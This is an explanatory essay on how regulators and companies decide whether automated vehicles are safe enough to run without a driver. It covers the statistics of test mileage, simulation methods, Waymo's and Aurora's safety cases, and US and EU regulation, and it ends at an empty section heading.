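These extra tests can be too strict. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The British draft forbids only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. The European version protects small groups better, but if regulators divide road users into enough groups, some group will look worse off by chance. Crashes involving wheelchair users, for instance, are probably too rare to show whether their risk has risen or fallen. Regulators could demand crash statistics for large groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and rely on tests of whether the car detects and avoids people in smaller groups.

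No fleet could operate if a single negligent act disqualified it, and neither could any large group of human drivers. A more workable rule would require the company to investigate the act and correct its cause. Because the cars share software, one correction can reach all of them, whereas a fine can change only one motorist's driving. The British focus on behaviour suits this approach, because after a crash a regulator can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have done the same thing, regardless of the fleet's average.

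### How safe does the public want it to be?

Surveys suggest that many people want automated cars to be safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen report that Liu and colleagues (2018) found people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for traditional ones, and only 3% wanted looser ones. Some 79% supported a "vision test" to show that the car detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

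A regulator can't determine where to set the threshold from these answers. Standards for ordinary cars don't cover the driver's skill, so any test of how an automated car drives is already stricter in one sense. The vision test that most people supported would only require the car to match a human. People can also ask for more safety without weighing delay or price when a survey mentions neither.

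British findings are more moderate. The consultancy DG Cities found that setting the standard above that of a careful and competent driver could significantly increase support for automated vehicles, although safety was not a priority for many of the people it surveyed. For *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public had time to discuss the trade-offs. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

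They also found the phrase ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. Most described good driving by what a driver does and seldom mentioned crash rates. If the wider public thinks the same way, a company with an excellent average safety record may still lose public trust when a video shows one of its cars doing something no careful driver would do.

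## How much testing shows that it is safe enough?

Once a regulator has chosen a standard, the company has to show that its car meets it. The most obvious evidence is that the car has driven a long way without hurting anyone, but human drivers also go a long way between serious crashes. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death, so an average driver would probably also cover ten million miles without killing anyone.

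### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. In *n* miles it will have *rn* crashes on average. The chance that it has none is e^(−*rn*), by the standard formula for rare, independent events.

A clean record counts against any crash rate that would have made such a record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, the borderline rate is the one for which

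e^(−*rn*) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *rn* ≈ 3, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* miles without a crash, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To rule out a higher rate, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Serious-injury crashes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. If human drivers have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one are enough.

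One million clean miles rule out only rates above 3 per million miles, about 14 times that benchmark. An ordinary human driver at the benchmark rate would have an 81% chance of the same record.

The 95% means that a car with a crash rate right at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of such a good record. The probability that the car is below the limit may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before anyone tested it.

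The test also fails many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car that kills people at half the human rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as a human driver has a 74% chance. A single death therefore doesn't show that a car is worse than a human driver, but the company then needs about 435 million miles in all to support the same claim.

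### Why an improvement is harder to show

The figure of 275 million miles became well known through *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Other researchers had just compared the fleet with human drivers, but it had driven too few miles for any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough, and estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million.

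If automated cars drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, that shows only that they are no worse than human drivers. Showing that their death rate is 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with automated cars. A count of about 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Over 275 million miles, we would expect 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with automated cars, which is too small a difference to detect.

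If *h* is the human rate and *a* is the improvement as a fraction, the formula is roughly

*n* = 6.2 × (1 − *a*) / (*a*²*h*).

The 6.2 comes from the error rates that Kalra and Paddock chose. They accepted a 5% chance of declaring an improvement where there was none, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because *a* is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. Proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

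| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to rule out a higher rate | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Serious-injury crashes | 0.21 | 14 million | 590 million |
| Reported injuries | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.9 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the row for serious-injury crashes come from applying the same formulas to the benchmark of 0.21. The other figures are from Kalra and Paddock, who also calculated that just measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on about 96 deaths.

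A car's rate of minor crashes can be measured quickly, as the table shows, but a low rate doesn't prove that the car is safe. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper may still fail to see a pedestrian at night. The human benchmark is also least reliable for minor crashes, because drivers don't report many of them. Adding an estimate of the unreported ones doubles the human crash rate, from 1.9 to 3.8 per million miles. A robotaxi company that records every scrape would look much worse than it is if compared with the lower figure.

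Kalra and Paddock made several assumptions that lower the test mileage required. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Their benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate, so automated cars would have to drive further to show that they match it.

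Kalra and Paddock's estimates in years are out of date because fleets have grown. At the pace they assumed, Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about five months. But Waymo reached that size only after it removed the driver, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove beforehand. They concluded that developers couldn't simply "drive their way to safety", and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

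### Supervised miles and old software

Before a company removes the supervisor, most of its test miles are supervised, so the 3/*n* formula gives an upper limit only for the supervised rate. Some companies also publish how often their drivers take over, and the number often falls during testing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that extrapolating this trend is not a suitable basis for safety claims. One reason to agree is that takeovers can become rarer because the driver has stopped paying attention, even if the car has not improved.

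The 3/*n* formula also assumes that the car, including its software, stays the same for all *n* miles. At the pace in the RAND study, 100 test cars would need about eight months to drive 14 million miles, and by then the company would probably have released newer software. Under a strict reading of the formula, the count of miles has to restart with each release.

Even a one-line change to the code isn't necessarily safe. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can be. They thought the only way to become highly confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

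They also showed why finding and fixing faults gets slower. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and are harder to find. In tests of one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing is very unlikely to reveal any particular fault of that kind, but a system with thousands of them could still fail often.

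### When testing alone can't be enough

Aviation engineers met this problem long before robotaxis. Their target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even if one critical system met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target prompted their earlier paper, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

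In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

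Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could avoid this problem by recording how quickly a program improves as they remove its faults and extending the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after they removed 23. But the last fault would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

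Testing faster than real time doesn't help much either when the system controls a flight. Such a system handles ten or more inputs a second, so a realistic test takes about as long as the flight. Faster testing does work for a system that makes one decision a day, because a computer can run through years of decisions in an afternoon.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion after also considering engineers' models of a system's internal structure and records of good engineering practice. They thought combining different kinds of evidence would justify more confidence than any one kind, but not nearly enough for targets this demanding.

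These results apply less strongly to cars, because the human benchmark is easier to reach. At 25 miles per hour, American drivers travel for about 3.7 million hours per death, so the aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter. A large fleet can eventually compare its death rate with the human one. But the same problem arises if a regulator wants the evidence before anyone rides without a supervisor, or wants the hundredfold improvement that some surveys suggest the public would like. To demonstrate that improvement, a company would need to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death.

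### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/*n* formula uses only the results of the test drive, so it gives the same answer for a car whose makers have spent ten years checking its design as for one that a student built last week. In the Bayesian alternative, an assessor starts with a degree of confidence based on earlier evidence and updates it as the car drives.

One approach starts with the probability that the software has no faults. A program without faults never fails, so an assessor who is 90% sure that a program has none can be at least 90% sure that it won't fail in any future period, however long. A period of operation without failures adds to that confidence, because it suggests that any fault the program does have rarely causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test this kind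 of certification theory.

Because nobody can plausibly claim that the machine-learning software in a robotaxi has no faults, Zhao and colleagues start with confidence that the whole car has met an ambitious goal, such as being a hundred times as safe as a human driver. They suggest that some of that confidence might be justified by a simpler backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check more thoroughly.

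With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor can state a single belief, such as "I'm 90% sure that the car meets the goal," instead of saying how likely every possible crash rate is. The method then fills in the rest of the assessor's beliefs in the way least favourable to the company's claim.

If there is 90% confidence that the car meets its goal, the odds that it does are 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. The least favourable assumption is that a car that misses its goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver. Such a car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with more than 99% for a car that meets the goal. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to about 19 to 1, which gives the required 95% confidence.

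This is only a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but the reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence. An assessor who begins only 10% sure that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles. A skeptic will ask how the company could be 90% sure that a car was a hundred times as safe as a human driver before testing it on the road. The calculation can't justify that assumption, but the company has to state it to do the calculation.

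The saving in test miles can also disappear once there have been deaths. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim that it was 20% safer than human drivers. Even with 90% initial confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 79 billion miles to support that claim, compared with 5 billion by the RAND method.

The same approach shows how much of an old driving record still counts after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the company needs no more miles. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs another 170 million, which is more than it drove to qualify the original car. The paper applies the same numbers to a car that moves to a new city.

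Other safety researchers recommend the idea in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) as a way to reduce testing to a feasible level when confidence is already fairly high. But cautious mathematics doesn't protect an assessor from poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

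### Replaying dangerous moments

Engineers learn little from ordinary miles of driving because hardly anything happens in them. Most substitutes for road testing therefore focus on the few seconds in which a crash is possible.

Engineers can begin with moments when a supervisor intervened. If the supervisor braked and there was no crash, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. To check, the engineers take the recording up to the intervention, let the automated system continue in simulation, and see whether it crashes. They must also decide how other people would have reacted, since a cyclist might have swerved if the car hadn't stopped. Salako and Muhammad warn that the result depends on the simulation and may not be definitive.

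Testers can also reconstruct crashes that human drivers had. From police records, they work out where each vehicle was and how fast it was going, then put the automated system in the place of one of the drivers. If it replaces the driver who caused the crash, the test is often easy, because a car that never drives drunk or runs red lights will avoid many such crashes without any special skill. Testers learn more by putting the system in the other vehicle, where it has to respond to someone else's mistake.

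A perfect score on reconstructed crashes could still be misleading, because those crashes include only mistakes that people made, and machines make different ones. Engineers also have to guess at details missing from police records. If they used the same crashes to develop the software, the score may not show how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

Some crashes were unavoidable by the time the danger appeared, so a raw score needs a benchmark. One option is to put a model of a good human driver through the same situations. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. It estimates when such a driver would realise something was wrong and how they would then brake or steer. Engineers can compare how many collisions the model and the automated system each avoid, and how severe the remaining ones are.

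This comparison comes close to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and it is demanding because real drivers are often looking elsewhere. But the model's accuracy depends on the evidence about how quickly people react. A careful driver also avoids danger, such as by slowing down near a school. If each test begins after the danger has developed, it doesn't measure how well either the model or the car would have avoided it. The choice of situations matters too, because a company could get a good total score from a hundred easy cases even if its car did worse than the model in the few that kill people.

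### Making danger more common

These replays can't give a crash rate, because engineers chose the situations. To estimate a rate, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic, make dangerous events more common, and then adjust the result to account for the increase.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently once per 100,000 miles, and a robotaxi crashes in one of every 50 such events. It will have one of these crashes per 5 million miles. Engineers can estimate that rate with far less simulated driving by using importance sampling. If they make violent braking 1,000 times as common in the simulation, they will see a crash about every 5,000 miles, and they then count each as a thousandth of a crash.

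The correction is exact only if the engineers know how common each event is. If people brake violently twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes caused by violent braking will be twice the estimate. And no correction can account for a crash that the simulation never produces, such as one caused by a mattress falling off a truck.

A University of Michigan team describes a full test of this kind, designed for outside testers who can't see how the automated system works, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team simulated the roads at Mcity, the university's test site, and gave each simulated driver a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby road user. They adjusted these chances until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix on real roads. At each dangerous moment,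 the simulation picks the vehicle most likely to hit the automated car and makes that vehicle's risky moves more likely.

The simulation identifies risky moves using a model of human driving in place of the automated system. This could make it slow to find errors that only a machine would make. If the automated car tends to fail in situations that people handle easily, nothing would lead the simulation to create more of them.

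The second paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. Over about 3,500 laps, the system crashed at an estimated rate of once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. Simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the real figure. This match is only partly reassuring, because the team tuned the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics.

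The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, the system sometimes replanned its path around another car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The Autoware developers fixed this fault after the team reported it. The system also kept going when an aggressive driver was about to enter its path, because the system had the right of way. It also stopped for cars that were facing a red light.

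The real system could be worse, because the team bypassed its cameras and other sensors and told it exactly where everything was, so it couldn't overlook a pedestrian. The result is also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which the authors acknowledge may perform better than Autoware. A thousandfold difference is much easier to detect than a small one. If the traffic model is wrong by a factor of two, Autoware still fails badly, but the same error could make a robotaxi look safer than a human driver when it is 40% more dangerous.

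### A driving test on a track

The Michigan assessment also includes something closer to a driving test, which covers 14 skills such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The team used recordings of human drivers to decide how hard each case was. When a car cuts in, for example, they judged difficulty by how sharply the automated car would have to brake. They left out cases that needed hardly any response and cases in which nobody could have avoided a crash. Of the remaining cases, they tested the difficult ones most densely.

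Each test case runs three times, and a single collision in any run of any case fails the whole skill. In simulation, Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it crashed in fewer than 3% of those runs. A simple pass rate across all the tests would have hidden that weakness.

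The results are older than the papers' date suggests, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) already contained the same crash rate. The earlier version reported that the tests covered 71.5% of crash types, while the new one gives their coverage as types accounting for 63.3% of reported crashes in the local county. By either measure, a system could pass the tests for all 14 skills without facing many of the situations in which people crash.

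A deeper problem with any test made up of selected cases is that a system can pass them and still fail similar ones. Testers can't try every speed and distance, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases. The harder the test, the narrower the range of cases they count as similar. This assumption is sensible for brakes or tyres, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that software doesn't behave so smoothly, because its failures can depend on an obscure combination of events. With the roundabout fault, for example, a system can pass when another car is slightly further forward or slightly further back, but get stuck when the car is in between.

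A real car may brake or steer differently from a simulated one, so the team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on a track. It had to handle a car turning left across its path and a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Both were dummies carried on low robotic platforms, so that a collision wouldn't hurt anyone. The Tesla had to rely on its own cameras, and it passed all ten cases.

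The team presented this to show that the method works on a commercial car, not to judge Tesla. Ten passes are weak evidence of safety anyway. If the cases had been randomly sampled, a system that fails a quarter of such encounters would still have had about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

They also drove a Lincoln running Autoware on the track, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car's brakes and tyres were real, but the team again gave it the other vehicles' positions. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. Engineers can repeat dangerous encounters this way without endangering anyone, and the Mcity equipment can also add the virtual cars to the camera images. Until testers use that feature, these runs show how the car reacts to a danger but not whether it can detect one, as a robotaxi on a real street must.

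## How do companies and regulators decide to take the driver out?

However a company tests its car, it gets very different kinds of results, such as estimated crash rates, scores on staged conflicts and lists of unfixed faults. In the United States, the company usually uses these results to decide when its car is ready, and how far a regulator can block that decision varies by state.

Waymo has published unusually detailed accounts of how it decides, the first in 2020, before it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company examines the step from a test driver to an empty car in more detail than any other change. This includes examining how the car copes with breakdowns that a driver would have handled. The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes a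 later version of the review. According to Waymo's public summary, *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

The twelve criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| What reviewers want to know | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Did engineers build and check the system properly? | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
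| How well will it drive? | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; obeying the rules of the road; behaviour around vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
| What happens when someone finds a problem? | Conservative estimates of severity; risk management; field safety |

For much of the first group, reviewers check whether engineers finished the planned work and did it rigorously. Unfinished work is a good reason to delay removing the driver, although finishing it doesn't show that the car is safe.

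The second group concerns driving. For the high-severity criterion, engineers list the situations that could foreseeably cause serious injuries. They then check how the car performs both when it creates the conflict and when another road user does. They also track how fast they are finding new situations, because a list that keeps growing probably has important gaps. A slowdown is encouraging, though it could also mean that the engineers keep looking in the same places.

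The third group covers faults and other risks. A bug that has only scraped a bumper might kill someone in slightly different circumstances, so reviewers grade it by its worst plausible outcome. They also rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. Any risk that stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "Escalated Issue", with a deadline and a formal review. After launch, the field safety team looks for new dangers and can suspend part or all of the service.

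### Predicting crashes without a driver

Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to the machine rate. Webb and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. Engineers can run the new software in simulation through recordings of earlier trips, which is fast and works at large scale. They can also test it in real cars and simulate only what the software would have done after each takeover. This is slower but more credible, because the software actually drove most of the miles. Waymo uses both methods, and runs closed-course tests to check that its simulated cars brake like real ones.

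Suppose a new release has one collision in a million miles with test drivers, who take control 200 times. In simulation, four of those 200 situations would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't intervened, so the predicted rate is five per million miles. If the human benchmark is six, the release passes. But the simulation may be wrong about how other people would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about this, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. If six of the situations would have ended in a collision, the true rate is seven and the release should have failed.

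Waymo uses crash data to set benchmarks for particular operating conditions and levels of severity, and gives the most weight to the worst crashes. Those crashes also have the least data, and different databases record severity in different ways. Waymo rejected two simpler benchmarks because an ordinary driving test covers neither near-crashes nor breakdowns, and comparing the system only with drunk, speeding or distracted drivers would be too lenient.

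### Why stops count

A car could keep its crash rate low by stopping whenever a situation was uncertain. The criterion of impeded progress makes this harder to overlook. Webb and colleagues track the trips that a car fails to complete, either because part of the system has failed or because the car has met conditions outside its limits. In both cases, the car should come to a safe stop. Engineers record how often trips are cut short, why, and how they end.

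If an automated car stops and can't continue on its own, a safety driver can often take the wheel and finish the trip. Without a driver, the passenger is stranded and the car may block a lane until help arrives. Records from supervised trips may therefore understate how much trouble these stops would cause.

The usual rate of stops may also fail to predict the rate on an unusual day. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, 829 of Waymo's cars drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Remote staff may struggle to answer if hundreds of cars ask at once.

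### The missing numbers

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets in their paper because, they explain, industry and regulators haven't yet agreed on any. One criterion, for example, gives its cut-off as "X%".

This is a good reason not to propose a limit for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why Waymo withholds its own targets, which it sets or reconfirms before each evaluation. Commercial secrecy is probably part of the reason, since Webb and colleagues called the company's test scenarios and metrics proprietary.

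Setting targets in advance is still good practice, because it makes it harder for managers to lower the standard for a release they are eager to launch. But Waymo's own experts recommend the targets and its executives approve them, and outsiders can't tell whether the standard was high enough.

### Who approves a release

A specialist is responsible for each method of assessment, oversees the analysis and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

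No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator rarely shows that a risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already running.

The board also decides how to launch. It can keep the cars out of dense fog, introduce the release gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage limit reduces the number of people a bad release can hurt before someone notices it, but a passenger in one of the first ten cars faces the same risk per mile as one in a fleet of thousands.

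Staff have several ways to raise a concern. Escalated Issues need formal approval, and senior leaders can question the technical experts directly. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Webb and colleagues add that anyone at Waymo can report a possible safety issue, and that on-call engineers can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour. But neither paper explains what happens if a specialist thinks the steering committee is wrong, or whether the safety executives can veto a launch that their colleagues want.

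### How testers at other companies decide

Other companies also rely on judgment, as Waymo does. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, say they decide that they have tested enough. They worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, mostly for large manufacturers.

Some compared results with requirements they had set before testing. Others looked at how many relevant situations the tests covered, or kept driving until the car's behaviour stayed consistent as the miles accumulated. One described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. Another treated official certification tests as the minimum and human crash statistics as a higher standard. Two said they relied partly on experience when results were unclear, and two said time and resources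 limited how much they could test.

Song and colleagues concluded that no single criterion determines when testing is sufficient. None of the testers had a generally effective way to define "safe enough". They could describe ways to find more test situations or make simulations more realistic, but not how to tell when they had enough of either. Some failures also appeared only occasionally, and engineers couldn't reproduce them to find the cause.

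The researchers interviewed only nine people and recruited seven of them through existing contacts. Nobody independently checked the interviewees' descriptions of their own companies' practices, and four of them had worked on automated driving for no more than four years. The interviews are therefore better evidence that testers find this decision difficult than of how common any particular method is.

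### Aurora's safety case and UL 4600

Aurora Innovation, an American company that develops driverless trucks, bases its decision to remove the driver on a safety case, whose main claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five smaller claims: the vehicle is proficient, it stays acceptably safe when something fails, it can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company corrects the safety problems it finds, and the company as a whole is trustworthy.

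Engineers divide these claims again until they can support each one directly. One such claim is that Aurora measures indicators of safety and uses them to monitor its vehicles. Aurora may support claims like this with test results, peer reviews or audits. The company says the complete argument contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence.

Waymo's and Aurora's approaches are more similar than they look, because Waymo's twelve criteria are also the main parts of a safety case. Waymo has revealed more about who makes the decision, while Aurora has revealed more about how its argument is structured. Neither has made clear how safe its vehicles must be, since Aurora's standard is only "acceptably safe" and Waymo hasn't published its targets.

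UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case should cover, including many hazards and common mistakes that developers might overlook. Developers choose their own tests and justify what level of risk is acceptable. An assessor could use the standard to discover that a company hadn't considered school buses, but it doesn't specify how many crashes per million miles are acceptable.

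In early 2026 Aurora hired the safety consultancy Edge Case to compare its safety case with UL 4600, federal guidance and other standards. Over three months, Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole argument and checked a sample of claims that it selected itself. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, consistent with good industry practice and actively maintained. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no role in choosing its projects and no influence over its reports.

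### The observer returns to Aurora's trucks

Aurora ran its first truck without a driver on 27 April 2025, on the motorway between Dallas and Houston, with its chief executive, Chris Urmson, riding in the back. *Aurora deploys first driverless truck in Texas* (Schremmer, 2025) reports that the company had briefed federal, state and local authorities beforehand. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* says it had also shared its safety case with several of them.

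Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the trucks. The person was an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, explained that PACCAR was concerned about certain prototype parts in its vehicle. He insisted that the trucks were safe without the change, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

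Accounts of the observer's job differ. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the automated system would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer would be able to intervene. The difference matters because a truck with someone ready to take over isn't driverless under the ISO/SAE standard.

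Aurora had logged nearly 440,000 "driverless" miles by the end of June 2026, but observers had accompanied its first-generation trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. If those observers were ready to intervene, the miles are evidence about the supervised rate.

In July 2026, after completing a new safety case, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks to run without an observer, using trucks from another manufacturer, International. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) reports that staff may still ride in the rear seat but don't supervise the driving. PACCAR hadn't changed its position. Its chief executive told investors, "We have no plans to take the driver out at this point in time," according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026).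 FreightWaves reported that Volvo hadn't fully approved operation without an observer either.

By October 2026 Aurora claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. Even if all those miles had been unsupervised and free of serious-injury crashes, the 3/*n* formula would rule out only rates above six such crashes per million miles. That is nearly 30 times the human benchmark used earlier, which isn't specific to motorway trucks. For now, the case for removing the observer has to rely mainly on other evidence.

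PACCAR's request shows that a truck maker, like a regulator, can get a developer to put a person back in the driver's seat. A truck maker knows its own parts, and it has good reason to be careful because its reputation and perhaps its money are at stake. But its influence is limited, because a developer can switch to another manufacturer, as Aurora did for its new trucks.

### Who can say no?

Texas didn't require a permit when Aurora began its driverless runs in 2025, but it passed a law later that year requiring one. California already controlled each step through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company that wants to carry passengers there also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo went through four CPUC programmes between 2019 and 2023: pilots with and without drivers, in which it couldn't charge fares, then paid services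 with and without drivers.

The DMV asks for more than evidence about driving. When Waymo applied to test without drivers, it had to document, among other things, its insurance, its intended operating conditions, its plan for dealing with the police and the training of its remote staff. California's 2026 rules extended the same process to heavy trucks.

A company that has a permit may still need approval for later changes. The DMV approved wider operating conditions for Waymo on 11 January 2024, and eight days later Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a revised passenger safety plan (*Advice Letter 0002*, 2024). Waymo had to return to the CPUC after another DMV approval in November 2025. The DMV can also suspend or revoke a permit, as it did to Cruise in 2023. According to an older news report on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, Waymo had to report any crash to the DMV within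 10 days.

No federal agency gives general permission to remove the driver. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well a computer drives. A car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet those standards with nobody in the driver's seat. A company that omits those controls may need an exemption from NHTSA, and federal law has long limited these to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

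One practical obstacle to driverless trucks was the rule that a driver who stops on the side of a highway must place warning triangles around the truck, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024. Aurora said it could comply anyway, but wouldn't tell the trucking publication Land Line how. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that in 2026 the agency let operators of Level 4 trucks use warning lights on the cab instead. The decision removed that obstacle but didn't certify that driverless trucks drive safely.

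Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate a fleet, as it did with Avride. If it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall. For a robotaxi, the recall is often a software update, which doesn't put a supervisor back in the car.

In the European Union, by contrast, an authority must approve a type of fully automated vehicle before it goes on sale. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) explains that the EU regulation of 2022 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving in comparable operating conditions as the baseline. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a target. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles; the American rate in 2013 was nearly three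 times as high. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

Even with approval in advance, regulators still have to decide how to judge harms that an average can hide. The review finds that the regulation doesn't make clear how an authority should deal in practice with anything beyond overall accident statistics.

### Should developers judge themselves?

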